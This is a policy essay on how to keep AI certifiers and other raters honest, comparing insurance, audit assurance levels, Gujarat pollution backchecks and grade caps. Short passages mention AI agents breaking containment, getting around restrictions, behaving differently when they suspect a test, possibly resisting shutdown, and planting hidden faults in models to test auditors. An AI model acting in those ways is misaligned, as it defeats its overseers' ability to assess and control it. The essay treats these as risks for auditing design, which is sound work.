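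Weil's criticism of SB 813 no longer fits the law. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that an early version told courts to presume a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person could prove otherwise. Weil wrote in July that the bill had failed, but legislators later passed a heavily rewritten version without that presumption. In the final law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit. The wording refers only to whether an audit took place, so a company might try to get some credit for an audit it did badly in. Weil's criticism of legal protection now applies better to Connecticut.

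Removing the reward from a voluntary scheme gives companies less reason to apply. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls California's framework "voluntary" and "flexible". Few companies might apply to it, even if its certifiers are honest.

The FRONTIER Act limits certifiers' liability. If a licensed certifier assessed a model that later caused a catastrophe, victims could sue the certifier only over death or serious physical injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. A company that lost $2 billion in a cyberattack that injured nobody could not sue the certifier at all. This protection may be meant to attract certifiers, since few firms would take on work that could bankrupt them after one disaster. But it also means that certifiers risk little besides their licences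 and reputations if they assess a model carelessly.

Supporters of private certification answer that the government can revoke a lenient certifier's licence. Weil replies that a government able to second-guess certifiers' technical judgments would have little need for them. Checking certifiers does take expertise, but the government may need less of it than Weil suggests. A public team that repeated one assessment in ten would do a tenth of the work, and it could compare certifiers with one another, which is easier than deciding from scratch how safe a model is. The team would still need people as skilled as the certifiers' staff, and enough independence to resist pressure from powerful companies.

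### The example of Underwriters Laboratories

Supporters of private certification often cite Underwriters Laboratories (UL), an American organisation that tests products for safety. Its mark is on billions of products, and the manufacturers pay for the tests. If manufacturers can pay UL without ruining its standards, perhaps AI developers can pay their certifiers too.

Weil thinks UL's history supports his view. It started in 1894 as the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau, backed by fire insurers. Electricity was new and dangerous, and the insurers needed honest assessments because they lost money when buildings burned down. In Weil's account, UL earned its authority during the decades when it answered to the insurers, who paid for its mistakes.

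UL still works even though manufacturers now pay it. Weil argues that this is because the people who buy a toaster are usually the ones it might hurt, so they want a mark they can trust, and manufacturers pay for serious tests to satisfy them. Much of the danger from frontier AI falls on people who are neither the developer nor its customers, such as a company that a rogue model attacks. Customers who are not at risk have less reason to demand strict certification.

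Appliances and AI systems do differ in this way, but less than Weil suggests. A faulty appliance can also burn down the neighbour's house, and many of the harms AI does, such as giving false medical information or writing faulty code, fall on its users. Certifiers paid by developers might therefore assess ordinary reliability well, because customers will notice bad work, but assess the risk of an attack on outsiders badly. New AI certifiers would also lack the decades UL had to build its reputation before manufacturers depended on its mark.

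### Making insurers pay for mistakes

Weil's alternative is to make AI developers carry liability insurance. The insurer would then do the certifier's job with its own money at stake.

The government would set a minimum amount of insurance for each kind of activity and check that insurers were financially sound. It would not have to decide which models are safe. To get insurance, a developer would let an insurer examine its models' capabilities, its safety tests, how much computing power it used in training and how widely it planned to release the models. The insurer could do this itself or hire a specialist firm, which would answer to the insurer instead of the developer.

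The insurer would then set a price, charging more where it could not judge the risk, so developers could save money by making their systems easier to inspect. Policies would usually last a year and cover the whole company, because a separate policy for every model would be out of date within months. The insurer would reassess the company after a major change, such as training a more powerful model or releasing one for anyone to download. It could also monitor the company throughout the year and require it to fix problems to stay insured. If the company's AI harmed someone, the insurer would pay the claim.

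Suppose a developer has a 2 per cent chance each year of causing $500 million of damage, and its insurer mistakenly puts the chance at 0.5 per cent. The insurer will charge about $2.5 million a year plus costs, but will pay out an average of $10 million a year. A certifier that makes the same mistake still collects its usual fee and may never find out.

Developers could still shop for the most optimistic insurer. If three insurers make honest but imperfect estimates, the lowest price will usually come from one that has underestimated the risk, for the same reason that the best of three honest credit ratings is usually too high. But an insurer that wins business this way will lose money, so unlike a certifier that attracts clients by being too optimistic, it has a reason to correct for the bias, which it can do by raising its prices.

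Weil gives a working example, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US car insurers fund to rate how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians. Pedestrians don't buy the cars, but insurers pay when a customer hits a pedestrian, so they want accurate ratings. Insurers also built the inspection systems for boilers.

Insurers would find AI risks difficult to price because there is little history of large losses. Weil replies that insurers covered satellite launches before there was any record of failures, and that nuclear insurance pools formed after a 1957 law, before any of the reactors they covered had melted down. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and some Lloyd's underwriters cover losses from chatbot errors. These policies show that insurers will price some AI risks, but not that they can accurately price the risk of one developer causing a disaster.

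Weil concedes that premiums will not reflect the most extreme risks. Covid-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion, and an AI catastrophe could cost as much or more. Suppose a developer has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a loss that size, and its insurance policy pays out at most $2 billion. The expected harm is $1.6 billion a year, but the expected cost to the insurer is only $200,000. The premium would reflect about 1/8,000 of the expected harm, so the insurer would have little more reason than a paid auditor to investigate the risk.

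This is a serious limit, because the FRONTIER Act's certifiers are supposed to assess catastrophic risk. An insurer might take great care over an incident that does $1 billion of damage, the bill's threshold for catastrophic damage, but much less care over one that does $1 trillion. Weil would add other measures for such risks. Insurers would have to disclose their assessments and accept liability for false ones. All frontier developers might share the cost of a catastrophe that any of them caused, as US nuclear operators do, and courts could punish companies for near misses. He argues that the precautions that prevent insurable losses, such as better containment and monitoring, reduce extreme risks too. His example is the July attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face, which involved containment failures that could also lead to something far worse.

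Insurers don't always want strict assessments, either. A generous rating on a private loan can let a US life insurer hold less capital. An insurance manager could also earn bonuses from selling cheap AI policies for years before a large claim arrived. Weil accepts that having money at stake isn't enough, and that insurers also need the capital to pay claims and developers must bear part of each loss.

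Insurance premiums could still be useful trust ratings. They have no top grade where developers can cluster, and small differences in risk can appear as small differences in price. To compare companies, readers would need to know the price per dollar of coverage and the terms of each policy. Even then, a low premium would be weak evidence that extreme risks are low.

### How deep did the auditor look?

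A developer can get a favourable certificate by choosing an auditor who judges leniently or one who doesn't investigate deeply. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which would show readers when an auditor had not investigated deeply.

| Level | What the auditor can rely on | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly information that the company provides, often about one system | A starting point for all frontier developers |
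| AAL-2 | More non-public information and fewer of the company's own statements, with a view of the whole company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions still, across more of the company's systems and processes | Not yet feasible; developers and auditors should run early trials |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible; trials should follow those of AAL-3 |

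Auditing the whole company matters because a model can do harm before anyone outside can use it. A certificate for a finished chatbot might not cover an unreleased model that the developer's staff already use, or whether a thief could steal it. Auditors at the higher levels would examine the company's computers, security and decision-making, as well as its models.

Certificates can also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model or its surrounding software could make an auditor's conclusion misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each conclusion holds, and to withdraw it automatically when those conditions change. The FRONTIER Act would give a certifier seven days to report that an earlier favourable finding was no longer valid. Without such a rule, a developer could keep showing customers a good result that it might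 not get again.

The assurance levels don't solve the problem of who pays. A lenient auditor with deep access can still write a generous report. To protect independence, Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships with developers, and that people wait before moving between auditing and the AI industry. They also want standard contract terms that would keep companies from shopping for favourable auditors.

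They also call for urgent research into payment models that would make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Most of the evidence on such models so far comes from other industries. Insurers could pay, as Weil proposes. Philanthropists could pay, though they may lose interest or have their own views about AI companies, as the Future of Life Institute does. A public body could also collect fees from developers and assign the auditors itself. Central collection would not be a new idea, since the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department charge large developers for the cost of registering them.

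Weil, Ball and a Fathom staff member all contributed to the paper by Brundage and colleagues, which treats payment by developers as a problem. Contributors didn't have to agree with the whole paper, but people on both sides of the debate over private certifiers were willing to be named in it.

### Pressure without fees

An evaluator who takes no money from developers can still depend on them for access. Anyone can test a public chatbot, but only the developer can let an outsider see an unreleased model, the training records or the security arrangements. Brundage and colleagues report that developers usually grant such access through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and can strongly influence what an assessment covers, when it happens and whether it is published.

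Letting developers decide which reports are published can make published assessments too favourable even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose evaluators examine 20 models and find serious problems in 8 of them. The developers allow all 12 favourable reports to be published, but only 2 of the 8 unfavourable ones. Readers see 14 reports, 86 per cent of them favourable, although only 60 per cent of the models did well.

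Evaluators may also be lenient because they want access to future models. A research group that built its reputation on testing models before release could be denied the next model if it writes a harsh report, and losing early access could hurt it as much as losing a client hurts a paid certifier. Even if no group softens its reports, developers may invite back the groups they find easiest to deal with, so that the most lenient evaluators gradually end up with the best access. Outsiders would find this hard to detect, because no money changes hands and a developer can always say that it had no time for another test.

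A legal right of access would help more than a change in who pays. The FRONTIER Act's July text would entitle a certifier to see unredacted records, question staff and examine systems. The developer could impose only narrow security rules, and the certifier would have to describe any important limits in its report. Developers could remove trade secrets and security details from the public version, and officials could ask the Commerce Department to review cuts that seemed too broad. A developer that refused access could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. Illinois's audit law also has rules on access and publication, but SB 813 gives certifiers no right of access.

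OpenAI has endorsed mandatory outside reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Its support is easier to understand if a developer expects to choose its reviewers. The FRONTIER Act would give rights of access to the certifier a developer hires. Evaluators whom no developer has hired would get no such right, although they have the least reason to please one. Brundage and colleagues suggest legal protection for outsiders who test AI systems in good faith. That would make it safer for them to test products already on sale, but they would still need the developer's permission to examine a model before its release.

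## Can checking the raters keep their ratings honest?

Checking raters can make them far more honest when a second team can repeat their measurements. The best evidence comes from pollution audits in India, where a reform that included surprise repeat measurements cut false passes by about 80 per cent. But repeat measurements require many cases and a reliable way to measure them, and judgments about AI catastrophes have neither.

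### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to file an environmental audit every year. The factory hires and pays an auditor, who visits three times, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the state's pollution regulator. The rules were tough on paper. An audit firm couldn't audit the same factory more than three years in a row and could lose its certification for filing a false report.

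Plants often paid less for an audit than the required measurements cost. They reported paying about $480 on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about $800 to carry out. In *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) concluded that auditors often skipped some of the measurements and filled in the figures on some other basis.

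They worked with the regulator to test a different system on all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. For 2009 and 2010 they put about half of the plants, chosen at random, under new rules and left the rest under the old ones. Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat $900 from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks, to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' measurements. These repeats were called backchecks. In the second year the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the backchecks earned $1,050 per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned $700.

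Late in the second year, the colleges also backchecked some plants that were still under the old rules, without warning the auditors. This gave the researchers independent measurements for both groups.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor? | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid? | The plant, about $480 | A central pool, $900 on average |
| False passes, as a share of all readings | 29% | About 5% |
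| Airborne particle readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| The same, according to backchecks | 19% | 14% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported about 85 per cent of readings as within the legal limits, while the backchecks found only 56 per cent. The gap of 29 percentage points is about a third of the reported passes. Auditors mostly reported figures between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, which were unlikely to attract attention. The backchecks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. The old system therefore compressed ratings as well as inflating them, because clean and dirty plants got nearly the same readings.

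The new rules removed most of the false reporting, though not all of it. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come simply from hiring more honest firms.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at plants under the old rules. Nearly all of the fall came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punishes plants. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in over 70 per cent of cases, compared with fewer than 10 per cent when a plant was only slightly over. The size of the fall is less certain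 than its direction, because a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules affect the average. Capping the most extreme readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14.

### Which part of the reform mattered?

Duflo and colleagues tested the reform as one package, so the experiment can't show what random assignment, central payment, backchecks or accuracy pay would achieve alone. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Without backchecks, an auditor could collect the higher fee and still invent the readings. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still win business. Even an auditor the plant couldn't dismiss would skip measurements if the fee didn't cover them.

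Two findings hint at the effects of separate parts of the new rules. At plants under those rules, reported pollution fell during the first year, then rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when accuracy pay began. Audit firms that had recently faced a backcheck also became more accurate at plants under the old rules, perhaps because they realised that someone might check those too. The researchers didn't randomise either change, so this evidence is weaker than the main result.

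Vehicle testing in New York State suggests that a fixed fee isn't enough to keep inspections honest when customers choose the inspector. The state sets the price of an emissions test, so testing stations can't compete by charging less, but they can compete by being lenient. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million tests at 11,423 stations. Drivers whose cars failed were 11 per cent less likely to return to the same station the next year, so failing a car could cost a station repair work as well as the test fee.

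Each additional station within 0.2 miles raised a car's chance of passing by somewhat less than 0.1 percentage points. Because only 7 per cent of cars fail, this means each extra rival led a station to pass about one in every hundred cars that should have failed. Stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles had no customers to lose, and they did not become more lenient when there were more stations nearby. This suggests that fear of losing customers caused the leniency.

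In 2010 New York officials also carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits of the stations, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. The audits may have prevented much greater leniency, but they didn't stop stations from responding to competition. Tighter emissions limits may not stop inspectors from adjusting results either. *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, by Pierce and Snyder, reports that more than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed as soon as a state tightened its standards.

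Payment also seems to affect the audits of working conditions that global brands require of their suppliers' factories. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) used data from nearly 17,000 audits to compare different audits of the same supplier. Auditors reported 8 per cent fewer violations when the supplier or its agent paid instead of the brand, a drop from about 6.5 to 5.9. They reported 4 per cent fewer when someone on the team had audited that supplier before. Nobody repeated these audits, so the missing violations may not all have been real. Brands also usually decided who paid, so payment wasn't assigned at random.

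Rotating raters regularly would bring in people with a fresh view, but it has a drawback when the work is complicated. Duflo and colleagues suggest that a financial auditor, who needs time to learn a client's books, should perhaps keep an assignment for more than a year. The same is probably true of AI certifiers, who would have to learn how a developer trains, stores and monitors its models. A public body could assign each certifier to a developer for two or three years and then replace it.

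Auditors who are independent of the company they inspect don't always do good work. *Auditor Independence and Outsourcing* (Palmarozzo, Short and Toffel, 2020) found that a global clothing brand's own auditors outperformed independent ones. A brand has its reputation at stake when it inspects a supplier, much as an insurer has its money at stake. A developer that audits itself is in the supplier's position. Auditors are more likely to be lenient when they hope to sell the same client other services, according to *The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring* (Short and Toffel). An AI auditor that also sells security advice to developers would have this conflict even if a public body paid for the audit.

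### When the inspectors may have become lenient

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) has inspected US financial auditors for two decades, and its recent results show how hard inspection findings are to interpret. It inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Its best-known measure is the share of inspected audits in which the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion. For the Big Four firms (Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PwC), this deficiency rate rose from 12 per cent in 2020 to 26 per cent in 2022 and 2023, then fell to 20 per cent in 2024, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*. In 2025 it was 8 per cent.

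CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) puts the odds of such a fall by chance at 1 in 14,000. If the earlier trend had continued, the rate would have been between 14 and 17 per cent. The post suggests that the inspectors became more lenient. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget and staff. Firms can also challenge draft findings in private, and the four reports are dated up to nine weeks apart, which might mean that some firms persuaded the board to remove findings. The post describes this as speculation.

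Other evidence fits the suspicion but doesn't prove it. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reported that the PCAOB brought 37 disciplinary actions against auditors in 2025, down from 51, and that its fines halved. But inspectors were still finding faults at the next two firms after the Big Four. Thomson Reuters' *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* gives 2025 deficiency rates of 34 per cent for BDO and 33 per cent for Grant Thornton. Either the Big Four really did improve, or any new leniency favoured the largest firms. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), which gives the profession's view, credits the firms with fixing problems that earlier inspections had found.

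The PCAOB picks most of the audits it inspects because they look risky and only some at random, so its deficiency rate can change when its idea of risk changes. In April its chair proposed using audit firms' internal assessments to help identify risky clients, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). This could direct inspectors to the worst problems, but it would also give the firms some influence over where inspectors look. Reporting a random sample separately would make the trend in deficiencies easier to trust.

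A deficiency rate is a rating of auditors, and it can drift like any other rating. A blind re-examination of some audits from 2023 and 2025 would show whether the firms' work improved. For now, outsiders can't tell, because the law keeps draft findings and the firms' objections secret.

### Should auditors earn more for catching violations?

A government could try to make AI auditors strict by paying them for each unsafe company they catch. In *Both eyes open*, Bova (2024) uses a mathematical model, not data from real audits, to argue that this would backfire. In the model, auditors first decide whether to invest in careful testing. AI companies then see what kind of auditor they face and decide whether to take safety precautions. The government can't tell careful auditors from careless ones.

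Suppose careful testing costs an auditor 1 unit and the bounty for catching an unsafe company is 1.2. Companies that face a careful auditor behave safely, so the auditor catches nobody, earns no bounty and loses 1 unit, while a careless auditor would break even. Auditors therefore stop testing carefully, and companies go back to behaving unsafely.

Bova recommends paying every auditor 1.2 and taking the money back if the government discovers that the auditor missed unsafe behaviour. A careful auditor keeps the payment and earns 0.2 after costs, because its client behaves safely. A careless auditor earns nothing, because its client behaves unsafely and the government takes the payment back. If careless auditors never detect anything, the payment only has to exceed the extra cost of careful work.

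This scheme is weaker in some conditions that resemble the frontier AI industry. In the model, if companies cut corners regardless of who audits them and a careful auditor detects 60 per cent of unsafe behaviour, that auditor has only a 36 per cent chance of keeping the payment. Careful work would then lose money. The benefits also shrink with about ten AI companies instead of 50. And the government can take back a payment only if it learns what the auditor missed.

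Gujarat's bonus rewarded auditors for agreeing with the backcheck, which avoided the main problem with bounties. An auditor at a clean plant could earn the bonus by truthfully reporting that the plant was clean.

### What a backcheck of an AI safety rating would involve

Suppose a certifier runs 50 safety tests on a model and passes it. A public body then picks ten of the tests at random and has a second team repeat them. It should pick them only after the certifier files its report, because a certifier that knew which tests would be repeated could do those ten carefully and rush the rest.

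The second team shouldn't compete for the certifier's clients or need the developer's goodwill. In Gujarat, colleges did the backchecks and were not allowed to audit the plants they checked. Duflo and colleagues raised the money for their central pool themselves, so a permanent scheme would also need steady funding, such as a fixed levy on developers.

Both teams have to test the same version of the model, so the developer would store a frozen copy, along with the standing instructions, filters and tools the model had during the first test. In this respect AI is easier to backcheck than a factory, because a factory's emissions change from day to day, while a second team can test a stored model a year later. The model's answers may vary between runs, so the team should repeat some tests several times to learn how much disagreement to expect from chance.

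The second team also needs the same access as the certifier. If the certifier tested the model without its filters and read its training records, the second team must be able to do both. Otherwise, the developer or the certifier could blame any disagreement on something the second team hadn't seen.

Finally, the public body would publish each certifier's discrepancy rate, which is the share of its passes that the second team would have failed, and the number of backchecks used to calculate it. It should also publish the share of the certifier's failures that the second team would have passed, so that a certifier can't look careful just by being harsh. The second team makes mistakes too, so when the teams disagree, a third group could read the model's answers to decide which team was right.

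Backchecks can reveal a lenient certifier even when each disagreement is small. Suppose a second team repeats 20 of the certifier's tests and gives a lower score in 16 and a higher score in four. Each gap may be small enough to be explained by chance. But if both teams were equally strict, the second team would give a lower score in at least 16 of the 20 tests only about 0.6 per cent of the time.

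### How many backchecks are enough?

If a share q of a certifier's passes are false, the chance that n random backchecks include at least one false pass is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

This assumes that the second team recognises every false pass it examines. The number of backchecks needed for a 95 per cent chance rises steeply as false passes become rarer.

| False passes, as a share of all passes | Backchecks needed | Passes the certifier must issue if the public body checks 20% |
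|---|---|---|
| 29% | 9 | 45 |
| 10% | 29 | 145 |
| 5% | 59 | 295 |
| 1% | 299 | 1,495 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 14,975 |

Nine backchecks would probably expose a certifier nearly as unreliable as Gujarat's old auditors. A certifier that wrongly passes one case in a hundred is much harder to catch, and that rate may be far too high for dangerous systems. Even if 30 backchecks find nothing wrong, the true share of false passes could be as high as 9.5 per cent.

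Gujarat had hundreds of plants and several pollutants to measure at each, but there are few frontier AI developers. If six developers each received a certifier's report every six months, there would be 12 reports a year. A second team that repeated the work behind every report would need about 25 years to complete 299 backchecks.

Counting individual tests gives a larger sample. Twelve reports with 50 tests each contain 600 tests, so a 20 per cent sample would be 120. But tests in the same report share the same staff, methods and often the same AI judge, so one flawed practice could affect many of them. The 120 backchecks would then provide only as much information as far fewer independent ones. Each report also has only one overall conclusion, such as whether the remaining risk of a catastrophe is acceptable, and readers most need to trust that conclusion.

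Backchecks can still deter deliberate leniency even when there are too few of them to measure it. For the certifier with a $200 million licence in the earlier example, a 10 per cent chance of losing it was enough to make leniency unprofitable. Repeating a fifth of all reports would create that risk even if the second team recognised only half of the lenient ones, provided that the regulator revoked the licence whenever leniency was found. Backchecks don't deter honest mistakes, because a certifier that doesn't know it is wrong doesn't expect to be penalised.

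### Scoring raters against later incidents

Another way to check raters is to compare their ratings with what happens later, as banks do when they count defaults. This requires raters to state probabilities, because no incident can prove a vague label like "low risk" wrong.

This works well for fairly common harms. Suppose that two raters assess the same 100 AI systems. One gives each system a 1 per cent chance of a serious incident within a year, and the other gives each a 5 per cent chance. If five systems have incidents, that result is about 62 times as likely under the second rater's estimate as under the first's:

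(0.05/0.01)⁵ × (0.95/0.99)⁹⁵ ≈ 62.

A single year is enough to show which rater was too optimistic, if incidents at different systems are independent.

For catastrophes, the same method is nearly useless. Suppose one rater puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 for each of six developers, and another puts it at 1 in 1,000. Ten years without a catastrophe would favour the more optimistic rater by a factor of only 1.06. It would take about 550 years without one to favour that rater by 20 to 1. A catastrophe would be strong evidence for the more pessimistic rater, but that evidence would come too late to serve as a warning.

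Near misses are more common, so raters could also predict those, such as how often a developer's agents will get around their restrictions. But the developer usually learns about a near miss first. If incidents lower a rater's score, the rater benefits when a client doesn't report them, and the two may agree to define incidents narrowly. Someone other than the rater would therefore have to collect the reports.

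Raters are also hard to check because models change. By the time something goes wrong, the developer may have updated the model or given it new tools, and the rater can say the rating applied to an earlier version. Keeping a frozen copy of the rated version would let investigators test whether it had the same fault.

Ratings can also change the outcomes that people use to judge them. The dirtiest plants in Gujarat polluted less once auditors reported more honestly. If an AI developer fixes a danger because of a poor rating and no incident follows, the rater may look too harsh. A fair score for the rater would need to record what the developer changed after the rating, as well as whether anything went wrong.

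### Failures that both teams miss

Backchecks measure agreement, and two teams can agree because they made the same mistake. Suppose each team has a 30 per cent chance of missing a dangerous behaviour. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss it 9 per cent of the time. If they use the same tests and the same AI judge, both may miss it nearly 30 per cent of the time, and the published discrepancy rate will be so low that the ratings look more reliable than they are.

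A second laboratory running the same emissions test on Volkswagen's diesel cars, for example, would have confirmed the first one's results. The company had installed devices that could detect when a car was being tested in a laboratory and change how it behaved, as Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* explains. Researchers at West Virginia University found the excess pollution by measuring emissions on the road, according to AEI's *The Volkswagen emissions scandal and the urge for collective punishment*.

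A second team should repeat some of the certifier's tests exactly to check its honesty. Since AI models may also behave differently when they suspect a test, the team should check the certifier's conclusions by examining the same risks with different methods, such as studying records of real use or writing its own long tasks. If the two methods disagree, this doesn't show that the certifier was lenient, so the public body should report these results separately from the discrepancy rate.

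Some judgments can't be tested directly. A second team checking the ratings can't safely let a model try to cause a catastrophe, and nobody can directly measure whether a more capable model would resist being shut down. The second team would have to rely on much the same indirect evidence and arguments as the original raters.

One way around this is to plant faults. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman, in which whoever hires a monitor secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. A public body could train a hidden dangerous behaviour into a copy of a model, give that copy to certifiers as if it were ordinary, and count how many find the fault. It would know the right answer without waiting for an incident. A certifier that found only four of ten planted faults would struggle to defend a "low risk" rating based on finding nothing. Finding all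 ten would be weaker evidence in the certifier's favour, because the public body can plant only the kinds of fault it has already thought of.

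## Do forced distributions make ratings informative again?

Forced distributions make top marks rare again, but they make ratings more informative only if raters can already tell who is better and the group is large enough for the quota to fit. In a laboratory experiment, workers produced more when supervisors had to give them different marks, but less when they could also sabotage each other. Caps have lowered university grades, with some drawbacks, and the US government has only just begun to cap its staff's ratings. A forced distribution would work poorly for AI developers, because there are few of them and the public mainly needs to know whether any of them is safe enough.

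### Curves, caps and rankings

A full curve fixes the share of people who get each mark. For example, a manager might have to rate 20 per cent of staff at the top, 70 per cent in the middle and 10 per cent at the bottom. A cap limits only the top marks, so a manager can give fewer than the limit and needn't rate anyone at the bottom. A ranking puts people in order from first to last.

Suppose a manager has ten employees and all did excellent work. Under the curve, the manager must rate one of them poor. Under a 20 per cent cap, the manager must rate eight of them below the top mark. If all ten did mediocre work instead, the curve would still require two top marks, but the cap would let the manager give none. A ranking would look the same in both cases.

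How much any of these rules can achieve depends on why ratings were bunched together before. Forcing managers to choose reveals who is better if they already know but avoid saying so, but managers who can't tell will have to guess, choose a favourite or let people take turns. Ratings spread out equally well in both cases, so the spread alone doesn't show that a rule has worked. Bol found that managers compressed ratings more when information about employees was hard to collect, which is also when they have the least knowledge for a forced choice to reveal.

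### Output and sabotage in the laboratory

In *Performance Appraisals and the Impact of Forced Distribution*, Berger, Harbring and Sliwka (2013) put people in groups of one supervisor and three workers. The workers did a dull counting task, and the supervisor rated them on a five-step scale. These ratings determined the workers' bonuses. Some supervisors could rate as they liked, while others had to put one worker in the top two grades, one in the middle and one in the bottom two.

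Workers under the forced distribution produced about 6 to 12 per cent more than those whose supervisors could rate freely. When supervisors can give everyone a good mark, extra effort earns little extra money, which fits Bol's finding that compressed ratings discourage the best employees. The effect was less clear among workers who had already been rated freely, as nearly all staff have been when an employer introduces a forced distribution.

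When the researchers then gave workers an easy way to sabotage each other, the forced distribution did more harm than good. Suppose the three bonuses are $10, $5 and $0. A worker in second place who spoils the leader's work gains $5, but would gain nothing if the supervisor could rate each worker separately. Refusing to help a colleague has the same effect and is much harder to detect. The gain in output is therefore most likely to carry over to jobs that people do alone.

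Companies have also used forced distributions to decide whom to fire. Scullen, Bergey and Aiman-Smith (2005), in *Forced Distribution Rating Systems and the Improvement of Workforce Potential*, simulated companies that regularly fired their lowest-rated employees and hired replacements. The workforce improved noticeably, but most of the gain came in the first several years. The size of the gain depended largely on how many people the company fired and how many left by choice.

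A simpler calculation shows why the gains shrink. Suppose a company's staff start out no better than its job applicants, and each year it replaces the worst 10 per cent with average applicants. Suppose its ratings are perfectly accurate and nobody else leaves. Average ability rises by 0.18 standard deviations in the first year, 0.11 in the second and 0.04 in the tenth. The gains shrink because everyone fired in the first year would rank in the worst tenth of applicants, but by the tenth year the company has to fire some people who are slightly better than the average applicant.

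The meaning of the bottom mark has therefore changed, even though exactly 10 per cent of staff got it every year. A forced distribution fixes the share of staff who get each mark, but the standard for each mark still changes with the group.

### Caps on university grades

The best evidence on a real cap comes from Wellesley College, which in 2004 limited the average grade in most of its courses to a B+ (3.33). A cap on the average is more flexible than a cap on A's. An instructor can give A's to a third of the class and B's to the rest, or give more A's by also giving some C's.

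*The Effects of an Anti-Grade-Inflation Policy at Wellesley College* (Butcher, McEwan and Weerapana, 2014) compares departments that had to lower their grades under a grade cap with those that already graded strictly enough. The first group included the humanities and most social sciences, and the second was economics and the sciences. Instructors in the affected departments complied, and grades at the top became less compressed. The cap hardly changed who received the highest honours, but it did affect the next level down.

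The affected departments lost enrolments, the number of students majoring in them fell by roughly 30 per cent, and students gave their instructors lower ratings. Gaps in grades between racial groups also widened. Some of the lost students may have been choosing their subjects more sensibly, because high grades in the humanities were now harder to get. But an instructor would still see a smaller class and worse reviews, which are the penalties that discourage strict grading.

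Princeton's policy, also from 2004, asked departments to keep A-range grades below 35 per cent in ordinary undergraduate courses. The target applied to a department's average over several years, but many students took it for a quota on each class. A faculty committee concluded in 2014 that the targets added to students' stress and that grades had begun to fall before the policy took effect. The faculty dropped the targets that October.

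If the committee was right about the timing, some of the effect came from talking about grades. Harvard's share of A's also fell in the autumn of 2025, after a report that asked instructors to review their grading but set no limit on A's.

In May 2026 Harvard's faculty voted 458 to 201 for a binding limit on A's. From the autumn of 2027, an instructor may give A's to up to 20 per cent of the students in a course, plus four more. The four extra A's make the limit much looser in small classes. Harvard FAS reports that supporters expect A's to fall from about two-thirds of letter grades to about one-third.

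| Students in the course | Most A's allowed | Share of the class |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 100% |
| 10 | 6 | 60% |
| 20 | 8 | 40% |
| 50 | 14 | 28% |
| 150 | 34 | 23% |

This protects small seminars, but it also rewards splitting a course. If a department could split one course of 150 students into ten separate courses of 15, it could give 70 A's instead of 34. Instructors can also opt out by grading their course only as satisfactory or unsatisfactory.

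Harvard set no limit on A-minuses, so many students who would have had an A will probably get an A-minus instead. Suppose that 66 per cent of grades are A's, 18 per cent are A-minuses and 16 per cent are lower. The entropy is about 1.26 bits if all the lower grades are treated as one group. If half of the A's become A-minuses, it rises to 1.45 bits. That is a modest gain for a rule that halves the number of A's, because 51 per cent of grades are now A-minuses.

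Harvard will also rank its students. The faculty voted 498 to 157 to replace grade averages with an "average percentile rank" when deciding honours and internal prizes. It should separate students whose averages now differ only in the fifth decimal place. But it won't appear on transcripts, so employers will have to rely on the grades. Ranking within each course also puts students at a disadvantage when they take courses with unusually strong classmates.

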